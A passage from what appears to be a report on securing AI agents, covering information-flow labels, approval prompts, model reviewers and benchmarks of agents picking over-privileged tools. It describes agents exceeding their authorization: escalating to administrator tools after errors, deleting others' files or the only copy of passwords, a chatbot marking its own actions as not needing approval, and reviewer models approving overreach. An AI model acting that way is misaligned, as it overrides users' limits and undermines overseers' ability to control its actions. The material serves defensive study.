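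Another approach lets the planner read everything and narrows the label afterwards. Costa and colleagues summarize a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that identifies which messages influenced a response, then has the model write the response again from those messages alone. The second step is essential. If the software only guessed which messages mattered and dropped the other labels, a wrong guess could release a secret. The rewritten answer can't copy from a message the model no longer has. (The choice of messages did depend on all of them, so a little information could still leak that way.)

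If an agent in the invented office reads 20 random documents but needs only three for its answer, the method would label the answer Restricted about 49 percent of the time instead of 99 percent. It requires extra model calls, and it doesn't help when the answer really depends on a Restricted file.

### Dividing the work among several agents

Companies increasingly give a task to a group of agents, which pass labels to one another along with their messages. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how the arrangement of such a group affects label creep, without using a language model. They generated over 9,000 random tasks of 4 to 20 tool calls each, with some calls needing the results of others. Certain calls introduced a sensitive label, and any agent that received or relayed sensitive material took on that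 label permanently. They measured loss as the share of calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one.

In one test, five agents carried out tasks of 20 calls, four of them sensitive. Compared with an ideal arrangement that had exactly the direct links the task required, sending everything through a central coordinator added about five percentage points to the loss, a hierarchy added four, and a ring added three. Linking every agent to every other did as well as the ideal. The coordinator does badly because it handles everyone's messages, and once it has relayed something sensitive, such as a salary figure, everything it relays afterwards is labelled sensitive too.

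Across nine arrangements, loss fell as the share of possible links in use rose, with a nearly perfect rank correlation of −0.96. With so few arrangements, the exact figure would probably change if others were selected, but the explanation is simple enough to make the direction believable.

Software has to monitor each direct link between agents. Linking five agents to one another takes 10 links, while linking 20 takes 190. Gregory and colleagues found that a random network with about 70 percent fewer links could come close to the fully linked one. Using more agents also reduced the loss, since each has a separate memory, as did giving the sensitive tools to a few agents instead of spreading them out. In the invented office, one agent might handle all the personnel files and send its results to the agent writing the report without going through a coordinator.

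No design removed the loss. Part of it is built into the measure, since four sensitive calls out of 20 count as a loss of 20 percent. The rest arises because later steps need the results of sensitive ones, and because an agent that has seen sensitive material keeps the label for its later calls, even those that don't use the material. The measure counts calls that a policy might refuse rather than actual refusals, so a company with lenient rules would lose less work than the measure's figures. Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents also need a safe way to lower labels, and they plan to test real agents next.

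### Who may lower a label

An agent should not be able to lower its own labels, because a document it was reading could then persuade it to do so. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as untrusted and counts labels, and the software that spreads them, among the parts of a system that must be trustworthy.

The user can make some of these decisions. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) extended FIDES so that a user can mark untrusted text as trusted. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. They considered letting users lower the label on secret text too, but left this out because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. A salary figure may be fine to send to the payroll manager and wrong to send to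 a client. Lowering its label would allow both, while approving one message to the payroll manager leaves the figure protected everywhere else.

A model can also check each release. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) introduces FlowSeal, which intercepts every outgoing message or edit. If the recipient is unfamiliar and the agent has read protected records, a separate model compares those records with the proposed text and returns either "safe" or "blocked". This checker is not given the agent's conversation, so an outsider who misleads the agent there does not necessarily mislead the checker.

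Across eight kinds of attack, FlowSeal leaked between 0 and 3.3 percent of the sensitive items. It completed 72.4 percent of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9 percent for the most useful of five defences that relied on instructions to the agent. Those figures describe the whole system. To see what the checker contributed, Shim and colleagues replaced it with fixed answers and repeated one of the attacks:

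| Decision about unfamiliar recipients | Sensitive items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Model checks each release | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Always block | 1.3% | 0% |
| Always allow | 24.9% | 79.4% |

The model kept most of the usefulness of allowing everything and nearly all the protection of blocking everything. It can't really have leaked less than a rule that always blocks, so differences of about one point in the leak rates probably mean little. Always blocking completed no tasks, partly because the simulated record owners never answered requests for permission.

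The checker can miss a secret that the agent has paraphrased, and it can block a message that names a protected record without revealing its contents. With the system as a whole, requesters received the sensitive records in only 32.7 percent of cases where the owner was willing to consent, compared with 61 to 86 percent under four of the other defences. Shim and colleagues attribute this mainly to agents asking for consent less often.

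FlowSeal's checker checks whether a new text contains anything from a protected record. It can remedy label creep by releasing texts like the travel note, which only inherited its label. It doesn't determine whether the record still deserves protection, which requires knowing what has happened since somebody labelled the record.

Some agencies are using software to help with that harder question. The State Department had reviewed 450,000 old cables with the help of AI by June 2024, according to the Information Security Oversight Office. The Public Interest Declassification Board saw the CIA's declassification tools in July 2025 and heard from a research laboratory that was testing models on real records. Neither body gives error rates for these systems. A fair test would also have to measure human reviewers, since the oversight office's 2006 audit found many of their decisions wrong or doubtful.

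### Harmless pieces that reveal a secret together

The third kind of drift occurs when harmless items become sensitive together. American rules allow "classification by compilation" only if the connection that the items reveal would itself qualify for classification. In a well-known example from January 2018, people noticed that a public map of exercise routes from the fitness app Strava showed the outlines of military bases. One soldier's run reveals very little, but the map combined thousands of runs around the same perimeters.

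The join can't detect this. If an agent combines three Internal documents, the result is Internal, even if together they show that the company is about to close an office. Nobody can label every combination in advance, because the invented office's 800 Public and Internal documents make 319,600 possible pairs and about 85 million possible sets of three. A person might never read the revealing three together, but an agent that reads 20 documents to answer one question reads 1,140 sets of three together.

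Lowering labels can create the same problem. Suppose the company decides that departmental payroll totals are harmless and makes them Internal. If a department's total is $412,000 in March and $405,500 in April, and the only change is that one person left, each total is safe to release alone, but anyone with both can subtract and find that she earned $6,500 a month. Shim and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in FlowSeal, since somebody could split a protected fact across several messages that would each pass the checker.

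A company can label a collection more strictly than its contents, so that an agent may open any one client's address but needs a higher grant to export the whole list. It can also limit how many records about the same person or project an agent may combine in one task. For secrets it already knows about, such as a planned office closure, it could write each one in a Restricted note and have a checker compare agents' output with these notes. The checker would then detect the secret in a report even if every source was labeled Internal. This wouldn't catch a secret that nobody had written down, and raising the label on one report doesn't stop another agent from assembling the same facts again.

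### Tools that change after approval

A tool's label becomes out of date when its maker changes what the tool does. In September 2025 Koi Security, a software security firm, reported that a new version of postmark-mcp, an unofficial connector that let agents send email, secretly sent a copy of every message to an address its developer controlled. Earlier versions had worked as described. If a company had reviewed one of them and allowed automatic updates, its label would still have described an ordinary email tool.

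Even a low rate of change adds up. Suppose a company uses 200 tools and each has a 2 percent chance of changing its behaviour in any month. After a year without checks, about 43 of the labels would describe tools that had since changed. If the company checks every month, it has only about four to review each time. (These figures are illustrative.)

To detect changes, the company can store a fingerprint of each tool at approval, which is a short code computed from the tool's description and program files. Changing a single character in them produces a different code. If the fingerprint no longer matches, the software can keep using the approved version or suspend the tool until somebody labels it again.

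Most updates fix small faults, so asking a person about every one would waste her time. The company could have its own labeller, human or model, examine the new version first, and ask her only if the new label includes an action, a kind of data or a recipient that the old one did not. Progent applies much the same test to changes in its rules. The labeller has to read the code, because the maker of a tool like the email connector would be unlikely to mention the extra copy in its description.

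Fingerprints work less well for tools that run on someone else's server. The company can record a tool's description and list of inputs, but the operator can change the program without changing either. No label can therefore guarantee what the tool will do with the text it receives. The company should treat every call to the tool as a disclosure to its operator, and send only documents the operator is allowed to read.

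## Asking people to approve access

Labels and grants can't settle every action in advance, so most agents can pause and show their user an approval prompt. A prompt protects something only if the person reads it and is willing to refuse. Research on phones, and more recently on agents, suggests that many people do neither, and the makers of coding agents now let models handle much of the approval.

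### Three ways to divide the decisions

In the simplest design, a person must approve every action. This needs no labels or rules, but an agent that takes 200 actions in an afternoon will interrupt its user 200 times.

Another design has a model review the agent's actions and involves the user only when the model won't approve one. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, part of the Codex documentation, describes an agent that works inside a sandbox, an area where it can act freely, and requests approval to reach outside it. A separate reviewer model approves or refuses each request and gives a reason. After a refusal, the agent must either find a safer way to continue or stop and ask the user. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's boundary doesn't change.

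A user can also set standing rules before the agent starts, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category of action. Products often mix these designs. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that a user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session, and the second option creates a temporary standing rule. Zhou and Zhang's definition of an approval includes one that expands the agent's grant, so a person who thinks she is confirming a single step may be giving the agent new authority.

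### What happened with phone permissions

Early versions of Android listed an app's permissions during installation, and users had to accept them all or do without the app. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others in a laboratory. In each group, 17 percent paid attention to the permissions during installation. Only 3 percent of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. Egelman (2012), one of the researchers, reported that 42 percent of the laboratory participants did not know permissions existed.

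In 2015 Android began asking for sensitive permissions when an app first needed them, and users could refuse one and keep the app. It also sorted these permissions into nine groups, such as contacts and location, so one answer could cover several related permissions. Asking at the time of use gives people context for judging the request. Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021) followed the real decisions of 1,719 people in ten countries and regions for 30 days in *A Large Scale Study of Users Behaviors, Expectations and Engagement*. People were more than twice as likely to deny a request they had not expected. They also denied requests with an explanation about half as often as requests without one. This finding is less reassuring for agents, because a language model can write a plausible explanation for almost any request.

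Grouping helped less with comprehension. *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?* drew on the settings of 4,636 Android users, 20 interviews and surveys of 1,559 people, and found that very few could work out from the system's own information what a permission group covered. A permission can also outlast the situation in which the user gave it. In *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android*, participants saw slideshows of a mock app and said when they expected it to access the microphone, location or contacts. They expected access after someone pressed a related button, but seeing this once did not lead them to expect access later in the background. Similarly, a user who approves "sending messages" so that an agent can reply to a colleague may not be thinking of the messages it will send next week.

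### A simulated day with 18 actions

Yan, whose test of tool labels appears earlier, compared the three designs in August 2026 on 113 Americans who did not work in the software industry. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of sorting email, getting to the airport and finishing travel plans. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

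One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, a model had already reviewed the actions, allowing eight and leaving ten for the participant to decide. The third group set a standing rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside the categories and ran automatically. Yan assigned each action to a category by hand, so errors in labelling tools could not affect the result.

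| Design | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Model review | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

Nearly all the necessary actions went ahead in every group. After adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 8.1 to 32.1 points. They blocked 14.5 points less than model review, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Standing rules reduced the number of prompts, but they did not save a statistically reliable amount of time once the time spent writing them was included.

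Participants left most decisions for later, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. Of the 35 people, 16 chose "ask" for everything. Of the 245 attempts at overreach in this group, "never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 through, and "ask" rules sent 199 to the participants, who approved 133 of them, or 66.8 percent. In the second group, the model referred all seven overreach actions to people, who still approved them 46 percent of the time.

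This table gives the share of prompts that people approved for each overreach action:

| Overreach action | Approve every action | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
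| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned tasks didn't call for it, whether or not the participant liked it. Most people seem to have been happy for the assistant to call the airport, so those approvals are hard to count as failures. Leaving that action out lowers the overall approval rates to 32, 40 and 61 percent, which hardly changes the comparison.

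People with standing rules saw a prompt only if they had chosen "ask", so the last column omits the most cautious participants. That omission doesn't explain the gap either. Even counting the 10 who had banned access to private information outright, 19 of the 35 people with standing rules (54 percent) ended up letting the assistant read private messages, compared with 35 percent of those asked to approve each action.

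The study doesn't show why people who wrote rules approved more. Perhaps writing the rules reassured them and made the later prompts feel like a formality. Their earlier opinions didn't hold them back much. Before the simulated day, participants had said how an assistant should handle two examples in each category. In 56 cases, a person with an "ask" rule was asked to approve an overreach action similar to one they had said the assistant should "never" do on its own, and 24 were approved. People in all three groups reported feeling about equally in control.

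The groups were small and supervised a simulation in which nobody could lose money or data, so a longer trial with real accounts might go differently. Yan first assigned people at random, but later recruited only for the standing-rules group to bring it closer to the size of the others. In the first 100 submissions, which left 16 people in that group after exclusions, the gap between it and the group approving every action was even larger, at 25.0 points. The later recruits therefore didn't create the gap, though its exact size is uncertain.

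### How often developers approve, and how often models do

Programmers approve even more readily. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93 percent of the prompts in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97 percent. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because someone who read every prompt carefully would also approve 97 percent of an agent's commands if 97 percent were harmless.

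Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, once per session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. About 17 percent of those who saw it early in a session refused, compared with about 5 percent of those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's reviewer model blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

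Of the 116 commands the model let through, the testers refused only six, so they would have added little to its review. However, the testers had nothing of their own at risk and may reasonably have assumed that a research company's test environment was disposable. Anthropic also sells the product it was testing. It supports the result with data from real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with model review. Users had chosen their own mode, so some of that gap may come from differences in their work.

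Many developers have stopped answering prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with the checks turned off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of staff had a rule allowing any command that began with "python". Since a Python program can do almost anything the user can, that rule sets almost no limit. Yan's participants mostly avoided firm rules, whereas these developers wrote them to get rid of prompts, so the rules allowed far more than their work required.

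Both companies now offer model review as the alternative. Anthropic's reviewer runs a quick check, instructed to err toward blocking, and then a slower check that reasons about the actions the first one flagged. On 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff, the reviewer blocked 0.4 percent. It missed about nine (17 percent) of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's history.

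Trębacz and colleagues illustrate OpenAI's results with 10,000 actions. The agent carried out 9,280 inside the sandbox, where they needed no approval, and the reviewer handled the other 720. The reviewer refused seven, and the agent found a safer alternative for four of those, so the user had to step in three times instead of 720. The reviewer also refused 90.3 percent of artificial examples of overreach. The two companies' miss rates aren't comparable, because each used its own examples.

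*Claude Code Complete User Handbook (2026)* lists model review as the default mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Limits that nobody stated

A reviewer, human or model, can enforce only the limits it knows about. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a set of 128 software maintenance tasks in which the user's goal is clear but its limits are not. They ran Claude Code on these tasks with its reviewer switched on and examined 253 actions that changed something. Claude Code carried out 81.0 percent of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized.

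Some overreaching actions never reached the reviewer. Claude Code lets the agent edit files inside its project without review, because programmers can usually inspect and undo such edits. These edits made up 36.8 percent of the actions. For instance, when the usual command for deleting old files wasn't available, the agent often got the same effect by editing the files that recorded them. The reviewer also missed 70.3 percent of the overreach it did examine and blocked 31.9 percent of the legitimate actions. Ji and colleagues note that their results don't contradict Anthropic's 17 percent, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests.

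In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues used the same tasks to find out why (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). The reviewer in Claude Code approved 54 percent of the overreaching actions, the one in Codex 93 percent, and the one in Qwen Code, a coding agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, 80 percent. In 132 of 143 cases, the action broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, one user asked the agent to delete old files from certain experiments but did not mention that colleagues' files were off limits.

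The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating whose items the agent could change, in which environment and for which piece of software. They gave the reviewers the same actions again:

| Product | Overreach approved, original request | Overreach approved, limits stated | Legitimate actions blocked, original request | Legitimate actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
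| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

(The first column differs slightly from the figures above because models don't always give the same answer twice.) Both kinds of error fell, whereas replacing the reviewer with a stronger model did not reliably help. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they attempted no overreach in 384 runs. This means that much of their apparent disregard for limits came from guessing what the limits were. But the added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were always complete and correct, which a real user's would not be.

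Some errors remained because a command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, which doesn't tell a reviewer whose job it is. Across the models that Yang and colleagues tested under a common procedure, 60 percent of the forbidden cancellations got through even with the limits stated. Letting the models see the results of the agent's earlier searches, which named each job's owner, cut that to 4 percent. But Anthropic withholds such results from its reviewer because an attacker could plant instructions in them.

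Codex had a different fault. In one run with the limits stated, its reviewer rated 76 of 84 forbidden actions as poorly authorized but still approved 16 of them, usually because the damage looked small or reversible. A user who writes "never" presumably doesn't expect the software to allow the action when the risk seems low.

### Settings that don't match their names

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems that take account of the individual user, mostly from academic research, with five commercial agents. They looked for systems that demand little of the user, state their rules precisely and enforce them without relying on a model's judgement. None of the 21 fully met all three criteria, and only six clearly let people change their permissions later. Several proposals reduce the user's work by predicting what the user would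 decide.

The commercial agents examined in May and June 2026 usually offered a choice between constant prompts and a model whose decisions the user could barely see or control. ChatGPT's ordinary mode asked about every action that needed permission, and users could not approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which works through a browser on a remote computer, had no such permissions, and it opened Gmail without the approval that ordinary mode required. Refusing access in ordinary mode would therefore have done little to protect a user who then switched to agent mode.

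The Claude chatbot had a "Needs approval" setting, but the chatbot sometimes approved actions itself without telling the user. In one case, it created a draft email and marked the request as not requiring approval. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool. In Codex, model review was a visible setting that users could turn off, but only for all tools at once.

In October, Anthropic announced that model review would become the openly stated default in most of its apps. The name of a setting still matters, because a person who believes she will see every email before it goes out may give the agent access to an account she would otherwise have kept from it.

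### Fewer categories to ask about

Nobody has tested how many categories people can set usefully. Yan's participants managed four without much trouble, but three of the four contained both necessary actions and overreach, so neither "allow" nor "never" suited the whole category. Someone who banned spending would have blocked the lounge pass but also her ride to the airport. Mixed categories only partly explain why people chose "ask", since 23 of 35 chose it for reading private information, even though every attempt to do so that day was overreach.

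Splitting the categories by consequence may help more than simply adding to them. These seven illustrative rules cover the same 13 actions as Yan's four categories, on the assumption that the duplicate itinerary the assistant deletes goes to the trash:

| Category | Rule | Necessary actions | Overreach actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message a person the task involves | Allow | 3 | 0 |
| Contact anyone else | Ask | 0 | 1 |
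| Publish something | Never | 0 | 1 |
| Spend money | Ask | 1 | 2 |
| Move something to the trash | Allow | 2 | 0 |
| Delete something permanently | Never | 0 | 1 |
| Read bank records or private messages | Never | 0 | 2 |

The user would see four prompts instead of about 11, and the rules would block four of the seven overreach actions without asking her. If she approved the remaining three as often as Yan's rule-writers did, the rules and her answers would together block about 68 percent of the overreach on average, compared with 59.6 percent for people who answered all 18 prompts. But these rules were fitted to a day whose actions were already known. On another day the user might want the assistant to read her bank records and would have to make an exception.

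An action should get a firm "allow" if it is a normal part of the work and easy to undo, and a firm "never" if the agent's job doesn't include it and the harm would be hard to reverse. Anthropic, for example, designed its reviewer never to approve sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants to do that has to leave the mode that uses the reviewer or run the command herself. Companies should set most of these rules, because they know which actions an agent's job includes and because Yan's participants seldom chose "never" for themselves.

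"Ask" suits the cases in between, provided they are rare and the person knows something the software doesn't. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 concerns overreach and people refuse 5 percent of those, as the testers did late in their sessions. The company would stop one such action for every 20,000 prompts. At about eight seconds each, the pace in Yan's study, that is 44 hours of attention. If a reviewer or a set of firm rules removed the routine prompts, so that one in five concerned overreach, and people refused 54 percent of those, as they did after model review in Yan's study, every nine or so prompts would stop one. (The shares of overreach here are illustrative.)

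It may also be better to ask about the whole task before it starts. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it shows them but only 3 percent of the permission prompts. They probably rejected many of those plans for being poor solutions rather than dangerous ones, but they were evidently reading them. A plan is also a natural place for the user to add a limit such as "only my own files", the kind of sentence that helped so much in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

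A prompt protects nothing if the agent can do the same thing another way without asking, or if the person can't tell what she is approving or has no authority to approve it. In the invented office, a manager who isn't cleared for HR shouldn't be able to approve the agent's request for a personnel file. The software should send the request, with the name of the file and the manager's question, to the person responsible for the HR compartment, who can refuse it or supply the departmental salary total instead.

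## What agents do with more access than they need

An agent normally needs approval only to go beyond the access it was granted. Within that access, it chooses its own tools, usually from far more than the task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, through an older kind of credential. The assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository its user can open. To summarize the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools in that repository. The rest is over-access, which matters much more when agents use it, as many did in tests published in 2026.

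### Picking the stronger tool

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, study what they call over-privileged tool selection, in which an agent calls a more powerful tool while a weaker one that would do the job remains untried. Let p(t) be the privilege of tool t, and let U be the set of tools that could complete the task and that the agent has not yet ruled out. Calling tool h is over-privileged if

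p(l) < p(h) for some tool l in U.

Such a call is not necessarily overreach. In one of their cases, a user asks an agent to enroll a student in a biology course. The enrollment system is briefly unavailable, so the agent uses an administrator's tool that ignores the enrollment rules. The student ends up in the course the user asked for. But if the agent had mistyped the student's number, the administrator's tool would have missed an error that the ordinary system might have caught.

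Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 scenarios, which Parkinson and colleagues later used for their privilege scores. Each scenario gives the agent five turns, three ordinary tools that each fail once, and three powerful tools that always work. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that each of the six tools could complete the task alone.

Six of the eleven models made an over-privileged choice in more than 30 percent of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, had the highest rate, at 64.9 percent. Three models stayed below 10 percent, including GPT-5.2 at 9.7 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 2.6 percent.

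Tool errors seem to make agents more likely to use powerful tools. Of GPT-5.2's 53 over-privileged choices, five came before it had tried any ordinary tool, 13 after it had tried one, and 35 after it had tried two. We can't tell from these counts what GPT-5.2 would have done without errors, because every run had them. Parkinson and colleagues compared runs with and without errors on three small models. When every tool worked, two Qwen models used a powerful one in 8.1 and 6.1 percent of scenarios. With errors, they used one before trying all the ordinary tools in 56.6 and 63.4 percent. The third model, Llama-3.1-8B, behaved the same with or without errors.

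The models' choices also depended on the kind of extra power a tool had. Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model, chose the powerful tool in 45.7 percent of scenarios where that tool skipped a safeguard, 42.4 percent where it used an administrator's authority, and 13.1 percent where it affected more people or records than necessary. Most of the models showed a similar pattern. GPT-5.2 was most likely to choose tools whose changes lasted longer than the task required. A company that puts only its bulk tools in a separate compartment could therefore miss the powerful tools its agents are most likely to choose, such as one that edits a single record without the usual checks.

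The definition is strict because it treats every untried tool as a good option, although an agent that has just seen two tools fail has some reason to doubt the third.

### Five hidden levels

Agents also choose more powerful tools than they need when nothing has failed. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, May 2026) tested ten models on email, online shopping and file management. Each domain had 20 skills and about 60 tools, arranged in five levels of privilege from viewing information to bulk or administrative control. The models saw ordinary descriptions that didn't state these levels. Narrower tools often required more details, such as the name of a particular folder, so broader tools were easier to use.

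In one task, a model had to choose a skill for each of 600 requests. The ten models failed on 35.5 to 52.7 percent of them, nearly always by choosing a skill at a higher level than necessary. In the other task, the model received a skill with its full instructions and had to choose tools for 1,543 requests. Failure rates were 45.2 to 66.6 percent. The wording of the request made a large difference:

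| Choice | Kind of request | Failure rate across the ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Required authority fairly clear | 3.3–16.7% |
| Skill | Wording suggests a broader scope than needed | 75.3–87.3% |
| Tools | Required tools fairly clear | 4.5–50.9% |
| Tools | A broader tool is more convenient | 75.0–97.8% |
| Tools | Request close to the skill's stated limit | 71.1–96.0% |

The tool figures probably exaggerate the danger. Li and colleagues count any tool outside the smallest sufficient set as over-privileged, even one at the same level, so adding a needless search counts as a failure just as picking a bulk deletion tool does. Their failure rates also include runs with no usable answer. On tools, GPT-5.4 chose too much access in 43.8 percent of runs, compared with 58.8 percent for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. Li and colleagues present GPT-5.4's higher overall failure rate, 66.6 percent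 against 59.3, as a sign that larger models can be less safe, but it was higher because GPT-5.4 gave no usable answer in 22.8 percent of runs.

The skill figures are harder to dismiss, because agents that chose wrongly usually chose a higher access level. Some of the requests were vague enough that a person might also have read them broadly. Even so, an agent that takes more authority when a request is vague will use whatever extra access it has been granted.

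The models often chose tools outside the limits stated in the skills' instructions. That seems to conflict with the tests of Claude Code in the previous section, where stating the limits in the request eliminated overreach. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a result similar to those tests. Removing the statement of what Claude Code was allowed to do from otherwise identical requests raised the share of runs with out-of-scope actions from 0.0 to 17.1 percent. In one scenario, an agent asked to tidy a folder also deleted the only copy of a product's passwords. The skill results may differ because a sentence in the request about the specific task is hard to miss, while the skill documents averaged 780 tokens, or several hundred words, of general guidance. No study has directly compared these two ways of stating limits.

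### Telling agents how powerful their tools are

If agents choose powerful tools because they can't tell which ones are powerful, labels should help. In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues added their privilege scores to tool descriptions, along with each tool's class (read, write or administer). Claude Sonnet 5.5 drafted the labels for all 3,264 tools without knowing which ones the benchmark treated as ordinary. A person who independently labelled 150 of the tools chose the same class for 82 percent and a score within two points for 88 percent.

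This table compares these labels with the instruction to use the least privilege and retry at the same level. It gives the percentage of scenarios in which each model used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones:

| Model | Neither | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 40.6 | 29.8 | 16.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4 | 48.0 | 21.3 | 6.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9 | 3.9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |
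| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 19.1 | 9.9 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Privilege labels reduced early escalation in every model that had a high rate of it without them. Llama's improvement is misleading because the labels also cut its task completion rate from 82.0 to 45.2 percent, and many of the failures came from calls to tools that didn't exist. Adding response times instead of privilege labels raised DeepSeek's rate of early escalation from 18.6 to 30.7 percent.

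However, this measure doesn't count delayed escalation, in which an agent tries each ordinary tool once and then uses a powerful one. The percentage of scenarios that agents completed without ever using a powerful tool gives a different picture:

| Model | Neither | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6.4 | 5.0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11.8 | 14.0 | 24.4 | 31.2 |
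| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.1 | 41.4 | 63.4 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 18.8 | 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5 | 14.2 | 19.9 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8 | 21.5 | 39.5 | 51.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9 | 52.4 | 68.9 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 30.0 | 20.0 |

With labels alone, DeepSeek used a powerful tool at some point in 71.3 percent of scenarios, up from 62.9 percent without them. In a task to publish an article, labels only delayed Qwen3.5-397B's switch to a powerful tool. Without labels, it tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools, got three errors and then used the same powerful tool. With labels and the instruction, it tried the first ordinary tool again, and the article was published.

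The instruction succeeds partly because it tells agents to retry, and retrying always works in ToolPrivBench. A real outage can last for hours, and an agent with the same instruction might then escalate. The second table is also unfair to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, often adding that it had deliberately left the powerful tools alone. This counts as an unfinished task, but many companies would prefer it to an unnecessary use of administrator access.

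### Three bands or ten points

Parkinson and colleagues also compared coarse and fine labels directly, on 100 of the scenarios and the two small Qwen models. The figures are again the percentage of scenarios with early escalation:

| Information about each tool | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 55 |
| Class, and cost from 1 to 10 | 40 | 39 |
| Class only | 40 | 56 |
| Cost as low, medium or high | 37 | 32 |
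| Short description of the tool's effect | 47 | 60 |
| Class and cost, with 30% of costs random | 38 | 44 |

Both models did at least as well with three cost bands as with the ten-point scale. Each percentage has a margin of error of about nine points, so the test can't establish that the bands are better, but there was no sign that the finer scale helped the models choose.

A label with only the class helped the smaller model but had no effect on the larger one. The class had three possible values, as the bands did, so the number of grades can't explain why their results differed. One possible reason is that the class describes only a kind of operation, so tools that edit one record or a whole database might both be labeled "write". The cost also took into account how much a tool could reach, how long its effects lasted, how sensitive its data was and whether it skipped checks. Or "low"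 and "high" may have been easier for the models to rank than "write" and "administer". A company that labels tools for its agents could test both kinds of label on its own tools before adopting a longer scale.

The random costs did little harm, even though with six tools per scenario, only about 12 percent of scenarios would keep all their original costs. But the original costs separated the ordinary tools perfectly from the powerful ones in every scenario, which few companies' labels would do.

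This comparison concerns labels that an agent reads, so it doesn't show that three bands are enough for granting access. An agent may choose well among tools marked "medium", but a grant at that level gives it access to all of them.

### Newer models

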